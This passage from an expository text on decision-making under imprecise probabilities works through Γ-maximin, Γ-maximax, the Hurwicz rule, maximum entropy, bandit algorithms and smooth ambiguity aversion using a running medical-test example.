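| What the doctor knows | Probability of H after "yes" | Lower expectation of treating | Lower expectation of waiting | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| f = 0.1 | 0.67 | 6.67 | 2.67 | Treat |
| f is 0.05 to 0.4 | 0.33 to 0.8 | 3.33 | 2 | Treat |
| f is 0.2 to 0.8 | 0.2 to 0.5 | 2 | 3.5 | Wait |
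| f is 0.05 to 0.8 | 0.2 to 0.8 | 2 | 2 | Mild treatment |
| Nothing about H | 0 to 1 | 0 | 1 | Mild treatment |

The mild treatment wins only if the range of probabilities extends both below 0.3, where treating is worth less than 3, and above 0.6, where waiting is worth less than 3. For the test, this means the doctor can exclude neither rates above about 0.47 nor rates below about 0.13. Evidence that excluded either the high rates or the low ones would change the decision.

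Statisticians developed the rule as a compromise between Wald's approach and the use of a single prior. Vimalajeewa, DasGupta and colleagues (2023), in *Gamma-Minimax Wavelet Shrinkage for Signals with Low SNR*, credit it to Herbert Robbins, whose paper appeared in 1951. I. J. Good summarised and generalised Wald's theory in *Rational Decisions*, a lecture given in September 1951 and printed in 1952. Vidakovic (2000) lists the printed version in the bibliography of his tutorial, *Γ-Minimax*, while other writers cite it for a more permissive rule, under which an agent may choose any option that is best for at least one distribution in the set. The subject grew through the 1970s and then became part of robust Bayesian statistics, for which James Berger's 1985 textbook is a standard reference. In economics, the rule is best known through the axioms of Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler.

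The philosophers Peter Gärdenfors and Nils-Eric Sahlin added a step before Γ-maximin. As Weirich explains in *Risk's Place in Decision Rules*, they start with every distribution consistent with the agent's information and rank these by reliability, which depends on how much good evidence supports each one. Reliability in this sense is close to what Keynes called weight. The agent discards the distributions below some threshold of reliability and applies Γ-maximin to the rest. Gärdenfors had introduced the maximin part in 1979.

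This step resembles the updating rules that discard models, but Kovach's threshold removes a false-positive rate because it predicted the observed result badly, whereas Gärdenfors and Sahlin would remove it because little evidence supported it. Suppose the doctor has good trial data for rates up to 0.4 and only an old anecdotal report of higher ones. Dropping the higher rates leads the doctor to treat, as the second row of the table shows. If instead only the manufacturer's brochure supports rates below 0.2, dropping those leads the doctor to wait.

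Weirich points out that by setting the threshold in this procedure, the agent chooses how much risk to take of discarding the correct distribution. But the agent cannot choose how cautious to be about bad outcomes, because the procedure always ranks options by their minimum expected utility. Weirich adds that the procedure needs states described finely enough for each outcome to have a definite utility. If the doctor grouped patients who respond to treatment with those who do not, the group's average utility could hide the worst case.

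### A game against Nature

Decision theorists often describe Γ-maximin as a game in which the agent chooses an option and an imagined opponent, called Nature, chooses a distribution from the credal set to minimize the agent's expected utility. In *Game theory, maximum entropy, minimum discrepancy and robust Bayesian decision theory* (Grünwald and Dawid, 2004), both players move at the same time, so Nature cannot respond to the agent's choice.

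In many games of this kind, a player does better by randomising. Suppose the doctor treats with probability 1/3 and waits with probability 2/3. If the patient has the disease, the expected utility is 10/3 + 2/3 = 4. If the patient does not, it is 0 + 12/3 = 4. This mixture has an expected utility of 4 whatever the false-positive rate is, compared with 3 for the mild treatment.

| Option | p = 0.2 | p = 0.4 | p = 0.8 | Lower expectation |
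|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treat | 2 | 4 | 8 | 2 |
| Wait | 5 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Mild treatment | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Treat with probability 1/3, otherwise wait | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

The mixture works because treating and waiting have different worst cases, so no single false-positive rate is bad for both. The doctor can benefit without getting the odds exactly right. Deciding by a fair coin has a lower expectation of 3.5, and any probability of treating between 1/6 and 2/3 beats the mild treatment.

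Randomising also helps in Utkin and Augustin's example, where taking action 1 with probability 5/8 and action 2 with probability 3/8 raises the lower expectation from 3, for action 1 alone, to about 3.79. The mixture has this value at the last two corners in their table, neither of which is the worst case for either action alone. We therefore cannot find the worst case for a mixture by checking only the worst cases of its component actions.

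No mixture can give the doctor more than 4, because at p = 0.4 no option has an expected utility above 4. So the most the doctor can guarantee by mixing equals the lowest value to which Nature can hold the doctor's best option. John von Neumann proved the first such minimax theorem in 1928. Grünwald and Dawid give a version for credal sets:

max over mixtures of min over p in Γ = min over p in Γ of max over options

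Both sides of the equation are expected utilities. The equation holds if there are finitely many states, utilities are bounded, and the credal set is closed and convex. If there are also finitely many options, some mixture achieves the maximum. Without mixtures, the two sides can differ. In the doctor's example, the left side would be 3 and the right side 4.

The equation can also fail when the set of distributions is not convex. Suppose the doctor knows that the test came from one of two factories, one with a false-positive rate of 0.05 and the other with a rate of 0.8. The probability of disease after a "yes" is then either 0.8 or 0.2. The doctor can still guarantee only 4, but the best option at each probability is worth at least 5, so the equation fails. Adding the weighted averages of the two distributions to the set brings back p = 0.4, and the equation holds again.

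### When randomising is available

To gain from randomising, the doctor needs a device with known odds that is unrelated to the patient's condition or the quality of the test, and must be prepared to follow its result. Suppose the device selects treatment, and the doctor then applies Γ-maximin again. Treating has a lower expectation of 2, compared with 3 for the mild treatment, so the doctor would abandon the plan. The same would happen if the device selected waiting. This is a simple example of the conflicts between plans and later choices that arise in sequential problems.

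The benefit of randomising also depends on when Nature moves. If Nature must choose a distribution before the device gives its result, the same distribution applies to both parts of the mixture, and the doctor gets 4. If Nature can choose afterwards, it can pick a false-positive rate of 0.8 when the doctor treats and 0.05 when the doctor waits. The mixture is then worth 1/3 × 2 + 2/3 × 2 = 2, which is less than the value of the mild treatment. In general, a mixture's value under this order is a weighted average of its parts' lower expectations, so it can never exceed the highest of them and randomising never helps.

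For the medical test, it is more natural to assume that Nature moves first, because the laboratory's false-positive rate does not change when the doctor uses a randomising device. If the ambiguity comes from a real opponent who can see the device's result before acting, the agent should assume the opposite order. Some agents may also prefer the pessimistic calculation when there is no opponent, because they will know no more about the test after using the device than before. But this preference reflects how they evaluate their ignorance and gives them no reason to think that the false-positive rate could differ between the device's two results.

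A doctor with many such patients can get the same protection without a device. If the same unknown rate applies to all of them, treating one third of those who test "yes" and waiting with the rest gives an average expected utility of 4 per patient. The doctor still has to choose which patients to treat, and a lottery may be the fairest way.

### Least favourable distributions

The least favourable distribution is the one under which the agent's best option has its lowest value. For the doctor it is p = 0.4, which corresponds to a false-positive rate of 0.3 and a weight of evidence of about 4.3 decibans, well inside the range of 0 to 12. A test of this strength gives the doctor the least help in choosing between waiting and treating. The doctor could do well by waiting if the test were much weaker, or by treating if it were much stronger.

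When the minimax theorem applies, the Γ-maximin mixture also maximises expected utility under the least favourable distribution. The agent can therefore find that distribution first and then optimise against it as if it were known. This is often easier than comparing worst cases directly, but it may not single out the Γ-maximin mixture. At p = 0.4, treating, waiting and every mixture of the two have an expected utility of 4, but only one of those mixtures also guarantees 4 at every other p.

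Grünwald and Dawid show the same difficulty in a simpler problem. An agent must guess a yes/no outcome, loses 1 if the guess is wrong, and knows nothing about the probabilities. Under the least favourable distribution, each outcome has a probability of 1/2 and every way of guessing is equally good. But only guessing by flipping a fair coin limits the expected loss to 1/2 under all distributions.

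The least favourable distribution also depends on the decision maker's utilities. If successful treatment were worth 20 instead of 10, the least favourable probability of disease would fall from 0.4 to 0.24, and the corresponding weight of evidence from 4.3 decibans to about 1. A statistician therefore cannot report a single least favourable weight of evidence for people with different utilities to use.

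Vimalajeewa and colleagues warn that intuition is little help in finding least favourable distributions. One exists for estimating the chance of success in repeated trials, but they think nobody could guess it, and it changes if we rescale the squared-error loss. There is typically none for estimating an average that could be any number.

### The link with maximum entropy

Γ-minimax has an unexpected connection with a popular method for choosing one distribution to represent a whole set. The Shannon entropy of a distribution p measures how uncertain it leaves us about the outcome:

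H(p) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

Under the principle of maximum entropy, an agent should adopt the distribution in the set with the highest entropy. The physicist E. T. Jaynes was the principle's best-known advocate, and critics have long disputed its rationale. Grünwald and Dawid develop an interpretation, published by Flemming Topsøe in 1979, in which the principle is a case of Γ-minimax.

Suppose the agent must announce a distribution q and loses −log₂ q(x) if the outcome is x. The loss is small if q gave the actual outcome a high probability. An agent who knows the true distribution p does best by announcing it, and the expected loss is then the entropy of p. If the agent knows only that p belongs to a closed convex set, the announcement with the smallest worst-case expected loss is the member of the set with the highest entropy.

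For example, suppose the doctor must announce a probability of disease after a "yes". Between 0.2 and 0.8, the probability with the highest entropy is 0.5, and announcing it gives a loss of exactly one bit whether or not the patient has the disease. Announcing 0.8 would give an expected loss of about 1.92 bits if the true probability were 0.2.

The proof is short when the agent knows only an average, for example that a die's average roll is 4.5. In this example, the distribution with the highest entropy, p*, makes each face about 1.45 times as probable as the one before it.

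- Because the probabilities grow by a constant factor, the loss from announcing p* is a constant plus a multiple of the roll. Its expected value depends only on the average roll, so it is the same (about 2.33 bits) under every distribution with an average of 4.5.
- No such distribution can have a higher entropy than p*. Its entropy is the expected loss of the best announcement against it, which is at most the 2.33 bits that p* costs.
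- No other announcement has a lower worst case than p*, because if the die really follows p*, any other announcement has an expected loss of more than 2.33 bits.

Grünwald and Dawid extend the result to other decisions by defining a generalised entropy, which is the lowest expected loss that any option achieves under a given distribution. The distribution that maximises this entropy is the least favourable one. In the doctor's case, it is highest at p = 0.4 for the choice of treatment and at p = 0.5 for the announcement. Someone who accepts Shannon entropy for the announcement therefore has no reason to choose a treatment as if p were 0.5.

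Grünwald and Dawid do not present this as a defence of either principle. Γ-minimax has problems of its own, and maximum entropy can conflict with Bayesian updating. They quote a referee's remark that their work had spread this conflict "to a new level of abstraction and generality". In the medical test, for example, the doctor starts with a probability of 0.2. The distribution with the highest entropy gives 0.5 after a "yes" and 0.2 after a "no", so the doctor's probability could rise but never fall. If the doctor took these figures as beliefs, the averaging property would fail, as it did for maximum-likelihood updating, though in the opposite direction. It is safer to treat a least favourable distribution as a step in a calculation than as an opinion about the patient.

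### Ties between unequal options

Γ-maximin compares options only by their lower expectations, so it can be indifferent between two options even when one is never worse and sometimes better. Suppose a new drug has utility 7 if the patient has the disease and 2 if not. After a "yes", the probability of disease p is between 0.2 and 0.8, so the drug's expected utility is between 3 and 6. The mild treatment has an expected utility of 3 at every p. The drug is better whenever p is above 0.2 and equally good at 0.2, but both options have a lower expectation of 3, so Γ-maximin allows either.

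Many authors, including Troffaes, first remove any option if another is at least as good in every state and better in at least one. This prevents some ties. Under complete ignorance, for example, an option worth 3 if the patient has the disease and 4 if not would tie with the mild treatment, but the screening removes the mild treatment. The screening does not prevent the tie between the mild treatment and the new drug, because the drug is worse if the patient is healthy. To favour the drug, the agent has to compare the two options' expected utilities at each probability in the range, or break the tie by their upper expectations.

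## Choosing by the best case, or by a weighted mix of best and worst

Γ-maximax ranks options by their upper expectations alone. It picks an option that achieves

max over a of max over p in Γ of E_p[u(a)]

After a "yes", the upper expectations are 8 for treating, 5 for waiting and 3 for the mild treatment, so the doctor treats. After a "no", waiting has the highest upper expectation, at 5.75, so the doctor waits.

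Unlike Γ-maximin, Γ-maximax always picks an option that is best under at least one distribution in the credal set. Treating is worth 8 at p = 0.8, and no option is worth more than 8 anywhere in the range, so treating is best at p = 0.8. The doctor therefore acts like someone who maximises expected utility and believes that p is 0.8.

However, that apparent belief depends on what the doctor wants. If waiting were worth 10 instead of 6 to a healthy patient, its upper expectation would be 8.2 and the doctor would wait. The doctor would then be acting as if the false-positive rate were 0.8 rather than 0.05, although the test had not changed.

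The rule also ignores how badly an option could turn out. Among Troffaes's six bets on a coin, Γ-maximax picks one that pays 4 on tails and nothing on heads, with an expected payoff between 1.2 and 2.88. A bet with an expected payoff between 2.28 and 2.7 loses to it because the rule compares only the top of each range.

### Why hedging never helps

A mixture's upper expectation cannot exceed the weighted average of its parts' upper expectations:

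upper expectation of the mixture ≤ λ × upper expectation of a + (1 − λ) × upper expectation of b

Here λ is the probability of choosing a. The average on the right is never greater than the larger of the two upper expectations, so no mixture beats the best single option.

Γ-maximax ranks the mixture that guarantees the doctor 4 below both treating and waiting. This is because treating and waiting have different best cases, which cannot both occur.

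A Γ-maximax doctor with many patients would treat everyone who tests "yes". If the true rate is 0.8, treating them gives an average utility of 2 per patient, whereas waiting would have given 5. But if the patients arrive one at a time, the doctor can see how the first ones do.

### Optimism when mistakes produce data

Suppose the doctor learns about the test only from patients' outcomes. Treating and waiting both have different outcomes for sick and healthy patients, so either reveals who had the disease. The mild treatment has the same outcome for everyone, so it reveals nothing. A doctor who applies Γ-maximin to each patient separately will give the mild treatment forever, at 3 per patient.

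A Γ-maximax doctor starts by treating, which is right if the false-positive rate is 0.05. If the rate is 0.8, only about one treated patient in five will have the disease. After 5 cases among 25 patients, a standard 95% confidence interval for p extends up to about 0.41. Treating is then worth at most 4.1, while waiting could still be worth 5, so the doctor switches. The mistake lost 3 per patient, or 75 in total, which averages 0.075 per patient if the doctor sees a thousand in all.

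Statisticians call this a bandit problem, after the slot machines known as one-armed bandits. An agent repeatedly chooses between options with unknown average payoffs and sees only the payoff of the option it chose. In 2002, Peter Auer, Nicolò Cesa-Bianchi and Paul Fischer analysed a rule called UCB1, for "upper confidence bound". The agent tries each option once, and from then on picks the option with the highest value of

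m_i + √(2 ln n / n_i)

Here m_i is the option's average payoff so far, n_i is the number of times the agent has tried it, and n is the total number of tries. Payoffs lie between 0 and 1. The second term shrinks as the agent tries the option and grows slowly while the agent tries other options.

Regret here means the expected payoff that the agent loses by not choosing the best option every time. If Δ_i is the gap between option i's true average and the best one, UCB1 guarantees that

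regret after n tries ≤ Σ (8 ln n / Δ_i) + (1 + π²/3) Σ Δ_i

where both sums run over the options that are worse than the best.

To derive the main term, suppose every true average is within √(2 ln n / n_i) of the observed one. The best option's upper bound is then at least its true average, so the agent picks a worse option only if that option's upper bound is at least as high as the best option's true average. The worse option's upper bound is at most 2√(2 ln n / n_i) above its own true average, so this distance must be at least Δ_i, which means that n_i is at most 8 ln n / Δ_i². Each such choice loses Δ_i on average, giving 8 ln n / Δ_i. The second sum allows for the rare occasions when a true average lies outside its bounds.

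If two options have averages of 0.6 and 0.5, regret after a million tries is guaranteed to be at most about 1,100, compared with 100,000 for always choosing the worse one. Tze Leung Lai and Herbert Robbins proved in 1985 that no rule that does well in every such problem can make regret grow more slowly than ln n. An agent who chooses by lower bounds has no such guarantee. If the better option starts badly, its lower bound may stay below the other's, and the agent may never try it again.

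This is the best defence of choosing by the upper end of a range, but it does not apply to a single choice, where no later patient can benefit from what the doctor learns. It also fails when the data are fixed. Suppose one drug has averaged 0.6 over 1,000 past patients and another has averaged 0.4 over four. The upper bound is 0.72 for the first drug and 1, the maximum payoff, for the second. It may be sensible to try the second drug next as an experiment, but not to adopt it permanently on this evidence.

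Even with repeated choices, the agent must be able to recover from mistakes, and the range must shrink as results come in. A doctor who never learned of false alarms would go on treating healthy patients indefinitely.

### The Hurwicz rule

The economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed a compromise between the best and worst cases in 1951. As *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty* (2020) recounts, it appeared in a three-page discussion paper on situations where the evidence is too sparse for any probabilities. Hurwicz weighted an option's best and worst outcomes. For ranges of expected utility, the rule ranks options by

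α × lower expectation + (1 − α) × upper expectation

An α of 1 gives Γ-maximin and an α of 0 gives Γ-maximax. Some authors put α on the best case instead, which reverses the two. Utkin and Augustin note that Daniel Ellsberg, whose experiments made ambiguity a central topic in economics, also suggested such a compromise.

| Option after "yes" | Hurwicz value | α = 0 | α = 1/2 | α = 5/6 | α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
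| Treat | 8 − 6α | 8 | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| Wait | 5 − 3α | 5 | 3.5 | 2.5 | 2 |
| Mild treatment | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The rule selects treating if α is below 5/6 and the mild treatment if α is above 5/6. It never selects waiting, although waiting is the best option at every false-positive rate above 0.3. This is because waiting has the same lower expectation as treating and a smaller upper one, and the rule uses only these two values.

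A small change to one limit can alter this. If the lowest possible false-positive rate is 0.1 instead of 0.05, the probability of disease after a "yes" is at most 2/3. The doctor then treats if α is below about 0.71, waits if α is between 0.71 and 0.86, and gives the mild treatment if α is above 0.86.

Randomising between actions can also be useful again. With the original limits, treating with probability 1/3 and otherwise waiting has a Hurwicz value of 4 for every α. This mixture beats always treating when α exceeds 2/3, so a doctor who is willing to randomise never uses the mild treatment. In Utkin and Augustin's three-state example with α = 0.6, the best mixture takes action 1 with probability 8/9 and has a value of 4.29, compared with 4.2 for action 1 alone.

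### Why only the best and worst outcomes might matter

Hurwicz and Kenneth Arrow proved that some plausible conditions force an agent to look only at extremes. Their theorem is about complete ignorance. As Arrow and Hurwicz (1977) explain in *An optimality criterion for decision-making under ignorance*, this means that the agent has no information that singles out any state, and does not even start from a fixed list of states. Maskin (1979), in *Decision-Making Under Ignorance with Implications for Social Choice*, states the conditions precisely. In plain terms, they are:

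- Adding or removing options does not change how the agent ranks the others.
- If an option is among the best, so is any available option that is at least as good in every state.
- Renaming the states makes no difference.
- Splitting a state into several makes no difference if every option has the same outcome in all of them.

An agent satisfies these conditions exactly when its choices depend only on each option's best and worst outcomes, and improving either one never makes the option worse.

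A simplified proof in *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty* needs only three states. Consider these options:

| Option | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| B | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 10 | 10 |

A and B each have the same outcome in states 1 and 2, so we can merge those states. A is then worth 0 in the merged state and 10 in state 3, and B is worth the reverse. Swapping the names of these two states turns A into B, so the agent must be indifferent between them. Renaming the original three states turns B into C, so the agent must also be indifferent between A and C. An option worth 0, x and 10, with x between 0 and 10, is at least as good as A and no better than C, so it is equally good whatever x is.

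But C is never worse than A, and in state 2 it is better by 10. If we require the agent to prefer C for this reason, the conditions contradict one another. The philosopher Johan Gustafsson has presented the same result as an impossibility theorem. That reading seems at least as natural as taking the result to support rules based on extremes.

Ben Larbi, Konieczny and Marquis (2010), in *A Characterization of Optimality Criteria for Decision Making under Complete Ignorance*, reach a similar conclusion without using states. They treat each option as just a set of possible consequences. Their main axiom applies when every consequence of one option is at least as good as every consequence of another. If we add the same consequence to both, the first option must still be at least as good as the second. Suppose x lies between 0 and 10. Adding 0 to {10} and {x, 10} shows that {0, 10} is at least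 as good as {0, x, 10}. Adding 10 to {0, x} and {0} shows the reverse, so the middle consequence x makes no difference.

Maskin derives the Hurwicz rule by adding two conditions. The agent must reject an option if another is better in every state, and its choices must not depend on the scale or zero point of utility. The agent then follows the Hurwicz rule for some α, except in how it breaks ties. To find α, we can ask what guaranteed utility the agent considers as good as an option that may be worth 0 or 1. If the answer is 0.3, α is 0.7. The axioms do not imply that 0.3 is a better answer than any other.

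### From complete ignorance to a range of probabilities

The doctor is not completely ignorant, because after a "no" the probability of disease is at most 0.2. A bet that pays 10 if the patient is healthy has an expected utility between 8 and 9.5, and one that pays 10 if the patient is sick has an expected utility between 0.5 and 2. The two bets have the same best and worst outcomes, but the doctor should clearly prefer the first, so swapping the names "sick" and "healthy" does make a difference here.

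We could instead treat each possible false-positive rate as a state, and an option's expected utility at that rate as its outcome. The theorem would then support ranking options by their lower and upper expectations. But the doctor would have to treat all rates alike, even if middling rates seemed more plausible than extreme ones. The proof also relies on moving outcomes freely between states, whereas a real option's expected utility is linear in p. Many of the rearranged options therefore do not exist, so ranges of probabilities need their own axioms.

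Economists call the Hurwicz rule for credal sets α-maxmin expected utility. In 2004, Paolo Ghirardato, Fabio Maccheroni and Massimo Marinacci tried to derive both the credal set and α from an agent's choices. They count a preference for one option over another as unambiguous if it still holds when both are mixed with any third option in the same proportions. These preferences determine a set of distributions such that one option is unambiguously at least as good as another exactly when its expected utility is at least as high under every distribution in the set. The agent's remaining choices show how it weights lower and upper expectations. The weights can vary between options, but a further axiom makes them constant.

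### Separating caution from the size of the range

The difficulty is that a cautious agent with a narrow range can behave exactly like a less cautious agent with a wide one. Suppose the probability of disease lies between c − r and c + r, and an option's expected utility changes by s per unit of probability. Its Hurwicz value is then

expected utility at c − (2α − 1) × r × |s|

Caution and width appear only in the product (2α − 1) × r. A doctor with a range of 0.2 to 0.8 and an α of 3/4 has a product of 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15, as does a doctor with a range of 0.35 to 0.65 and an α of 1. Both value treating at 3.5 and waiting at 2.75, and they would make the same choice in every decision that depends on whether the patient has the disease. Any α from 0.65 to 1 fits these choices when paired with the right range.

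Frick, Iijima and Le Yaouanq (2020), in *Objective Rationality Foundations for (Dynamic) α-MEU*, work out in general which combinations of α and credal set lead to the same choices. Unless the credal set has only one member, you can tell from an agent's choices whether α is above, below or equal to 1/2, but often no more. Hartmann (2021), in *α-Maxmin Expected Utility with Non-Unique Prior*, proves that the values of α that fit an agent's choices always form a closed interval.

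The same problem affects experiments. *Ever since Ellsberg* (Dembo, Kariv and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed the investment choices of 154 people who knew the probability of only one of three states. The best-fitting α was typically just above 1/2, which suggests mild caution. But this estimate depends on assuming that people considered every distribution consistent with what they had been told. In the paper's own example, an α of 3/4 with that full set predicts the same choices as an α of 1 with a narrower set.

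This overlap also helps explain a problem with the 2004 axioms that Eichberger, Grant and colleagues identified in *The α-MEU model*. With finitely many states, an α-maxmin agent satisfies the axioms only if α is 0 or 1. With two states, for example, the doctor with a range of 0.2 to 0.8 and an α of 3/4 behaves like a Γ-maximin doctor with a range of 0.35 to 0.65. The 2004 method infers the narrower range from the doctor's choices, and over that range the doctor's α is 1. The paper also shows that intermediate values of α are possible when the states form a continuum, but that is little help when the only relevant states are "sick" and "healthy".

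Equivalent descriptions of an agent can predict different choices after new evidence arrives. Frick and colleagues give an example with three states, in which an agent values a bet that pays 1 in the first state at 1/3. One description has an α of 3/4 and gives the first state a probability between 1/6 and 5/6, while another has an α of 1 and a probability between 1/3 and 2/3. The agent then learns that the third state is false and updates every distribution by Bayes' rule. The bet is now worth 0.44 under the first description and 0.5 under the second, so an observer who knows all of the agent's earlier choices still cannot predict the new one.

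Their solution is to ask the agent both which option it would choose if forced and which comparisons it regards as beyond doubt. The comparisons beyond doubt reveal the range. A doctor with a range of 0.35 to 0.65 is sure that treating beats the mild treatment, since treating is worth at least 3.5. A doctor with a range of 0.2 to 0.8 is not sure, since treating could be worth only 2. Once we know the range, forced choices determine α. Under the key axiom, an agent should choose one option over another if its worst and best cases are both at least as good. This approach also makes updating well defined, although α may differ after different evidence and the agent may still abandon earlier plans.

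Hartmann later gave axioms for the model in terms of choices alone, for every α except 1/2, using pairs of options whose payoffs mirror each other. *Hoping for the best while preparing for the worst*, by Bardier, Dong-Xuan and Nguyen (first posted in 2024 and since revised), starts from an agent who prefers one option to another only if it is at least as good in both the best and worst cases. A doctor with these preferences prefers treating (2 to 8) to waiting (2 to 5), but cannot rank either against the mild treatment (exactly 3). Under the paper's axioms, extending this partial ranking to every pair of options gives the α-maxmin rule with a unique α.

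### What could justify a particular α?

Utkin and Augustin mention interpreting 1 − α as the probability that Nature will be as favourable as possible. This does not work for the medical test, because the false-positive rate does not depend on what the doctor does. With an α of 3/4, the doctor would value treating as if the rate had a 1/4 chance of being 0.05 and a 3/4 chance of being 0.8, but would value waiting with those chances reversed. The chances are the same for both options only if α is 1/2.

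An α of 1/2 gives the two ends equal weight, but this is neutral only relative to one way of describing the uncertainty. In the test example, it amounts to setting the probability of disease at 0.5, the middle of its range, and the doctor treats. If the doctor instead starts from the middle of the range for the false-positive rate, 0.425, the probability of disease is 0.32, and the doctor waits.

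More plausibly, α expresses a taste, like an aversion to risk. We can then measure it but not call it correct, and it is unclear whose taste should count when a doctor decides for a patient or an official decides for the public. *Equity and Aggregate Ambiguity* (Blanchet, Liu and colleagues, 2026) considers a planner with enough resources to make two of three buildings safe from an earthquake. If the planner fully protects two, exactly one will collapse. If the planner shares the resources equally, each building has a 1/3 chance of collapse, but the number that will collapse is uncertain because nobody knows how correlated the collapses would be. In the paper's model, a planner who favours equal shares must favour either ambiguity or risk. Setting α close to 1 to be cautious may therefore mean protecting people unequally.

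The choice of α can also depend on features of the decision. Repeated choices with feedback favour a lower α, because optimistic mistakes produce useful data, while irreversible harm favours a higher one. These reasons rarely support a precise number, but with the stated limits and no randomising, the doctor only needs to know whether α is above or below 5/6.

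## Averaging over the range, penalising distant models, and minimising regret

The Hurwicz rule uses only the highest and lowest expected utility of each option. Averaging also uses the values in between, but the doctor must then decide how much weight to give each part of the range.

### Averaging over evidence models

The doctor can treat the false-positive rate f as another unknown and give it a probability distribution. Statisticians call this a second-order distribution because it assigns probabilities to models that themselves assign probabilities.

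Suppose the doctor spreads the distribution evenly over every rate from 0.05 to 0.8. The average rate, 0.425, is then the probability that a healthy patient gets a "yes". The Bayes factor of a "yes" is 0.8/0.425 = 1.88, which raises the odds of disease from 0.25 to 0.47 and the probability from 0.2 to 0.32. Waiting is worth 4.4 and treating is worth 3.2, so the doctor waits.

It is tempting to work out the probability of disease at each rate, which is 0.2/(0.2 + f), and average the results evenly. That gives 0.37, which is wrong because a "yes" is also evidence about f. A rate of 0.8 makes a "yes" four times as probable as a rate of 0.05 does. After a "yes", the doctor should therefore weight each rate in proportion to 0.2 + f, which raises the average rate from 0.425 to 0.5. With these weights, the average probability of disease is

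∫ (0.2 + f) × 0.2/(0.2 + f) df ÷ ∫ (0.2 + f) df = 0.15/0.469 = 0.32

where both integrals run from 0.05 to 0.8. This agrees with the first calculation.

The doctor could just as well spread the distribution evenly over the weight of a "yes", from 0 to 12 decibans. Equal steps in decibans correspond to equal ratios of f, so half of this distribution lies below f = 0.2. The average f is 0.75/ln 16 = 0.27, and the probability of disease after a "yes" is about 0.425. Treating is now worth 4.25 and waiting 3.87, so the doctor treats. The table adds two more "even" distributions.

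| Quantity with an even distribution | Average f before the test | Probability of H after "yes" | Treat | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight of a "no" | 0.52 | 0.28 | 2.78 | 4.61 |
| False-positive rate | 0.425 | 0.32 | 3.2 | 4.4 |
| Weight of a "yes" | 0.27 | 0.425 | 4.25 | 3.87 |
| Bayes factor of a "yes" | 0.15 | 0.57 | 5.75 | 3.13 |

For a single test result, only the average rate matters, and the doctor should treat if it is below 0.3. All four distributions respect the same two limits, and each is neutral on its own scale. But they imply different things about laboratories. Under the second, the rate is as likely as not to exceed 0.425, while under the third it is as likely as not to exceed 0.2. The limits alone don't support either of these claims, though records of similar tests could support one or the other. Good's bell curve over weights of evidence also depends on a choice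 of scale.

Formenti (2026), in *Self-Confirming Equilibrium under Model Misspecification*, reports a related criticism by Itzhak Gilboa, Andrew Postlewaite and David Schmeidler of the principle of indifference, which gives equal probabilities to cases we have no reason to tell apart. They object that the principle does not distinguish symmetry based on evidence from symmetry based on ignorance.

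A doctor who rejects all four distributions can still use the fact that a "yes" fits some rates better than others. *A new axiomatization for likelihood gambles* (Giang, 2006) gives axioms for an agent who knows how probable the data are under each model but has no prior distribution over the models. The agent discounts each model by its likelihood relative to the best-fitting one, then combines the models by taking maxima instead of sums. The result depends on how the agent converts utilities into likelihoods. One natural conversion equates a utility of v, on a scale from 0 to 1, with likelihoods in the ratio v to 1 − v. With this conversion, treating after a "yes" is worth about 2.9 and waiting is worth 5, so the doctor waits. The best-fitting rate of 0.8 has most of the influence, as it does under maximum-likelihood updating.

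### Smooth ambiguity aversion

Averaging treats doubt about the test in the same way as doubt about a fair coin. Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2005), in *A Smooth Model of Decision Making under Ambiguity*, allow an agent to be more cautious about the first than the second. The agent ranks options by

E_μ[ φ( E_p[u(a)] ) ]

Here μ is a second-order distribution over the distributions p that the agent considers possible, and φ is an increasing function. The agent calculates the option's expected utility under each p, transforms it with φ, and averages the results using μ. If φ is a straight line, this is ordinary averaging. If φ is concave, a loss of expected utility under one p counts for more than an equal gain under another, so the agent dislikes options whose expected utility varies with p.

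For example, suppose the doctor considers only the rates 0.05 and 0.8, and gives each a probability of 1/2 before the test. After a "yes", their probabilities are 0.2 and 0.8. The average rate before the test is again 0.425, so the probability of disease is again 0.32. Let φ(x) = −exp(−kx), where k measures aversion to ambiguity. To express an option's value in units of utility, we ask which guaranteed utility is equally good:

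−(1/k) × ln( E_μ[ exp(−k × E_p[u(a)]) ] )

| k | Treat | Wait | Mild treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near 0 (averaging) | 3.20 | 4.40 | 3 |
| 0.5 | 2.42 | 3.94 | 3 |
| 1 | 2.22 | 3.43 | 3 |
| 2 | 2.11 | 2.80 | 3 |
| Very large | 2 | 2 | 3 |

The doctor waits if k is below about 1.57 and gives the mild treatment if it is higher. Klibanoff and colleagues prove that as aversion to ambiguity grows without limit, the ranking approaches that of Γ-maximin, as in the last row. Extreme love of ambiguity leads to Γ-maximax. They also show that only a linear or exponential φ ensures that adding the same utility to every outcome never changes a choice.

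In the limit, the probabilities in μ no longer matter as long as they are above zero, but with a finite k they do. If the doctor gave the strong test a probability of one in a million after a "yes", k would have to reach about 14 before the mild treatment ranked higher. The smooth rule therefore lets an agent consider a remote possibility without letting it determine the decision, which Γ-maximin does not allow.

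Two results describe what happens near the ends of the table. *Decision theory and the "almost implies near" phenomenon* (2025) gives conditions on φ that limit how far the smooth value can be from expected utility under the average distribution. In *Eliciting ambiguity with mixing bets* (2019), very ambiguity-averse agents behave almost exactly as Γ-maximin predicts, so an experimenter can recover their range of probabilities from how they mix bets.

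### Epstein's objection

Under the Hurwicz rule, a cautious agent with a narrow range can behave just like a less cautious agent with a wide one. Klibanoff and colleagues wanted to separate the agent's beliefs, described by μ, from its attitude to ambiguity, described by φ. To identify μ and φ, they consider bets on which distribution is correct, such as a bet on the laboratory's true false-positive rate, and assume that the agent maximises expected utility in these bets. A concave φ then means the agent is more averse to risk in these bets than in lotteries with known odds.

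The economist Larry Epstein attacked that assumption in *A Paradox for the "Smooth Ambiguity" Model of Preference* (2010). He describes an urn with three balls, one of them red and the others blue or green. A draw from a second urn, which has one ball labelled r and two labelled b or g in unknown proportions, decides the colours of the other two balls. If r is drawn, one is blue and one is green. If b is drawn, both are blue, and if g is drawn, both are green.

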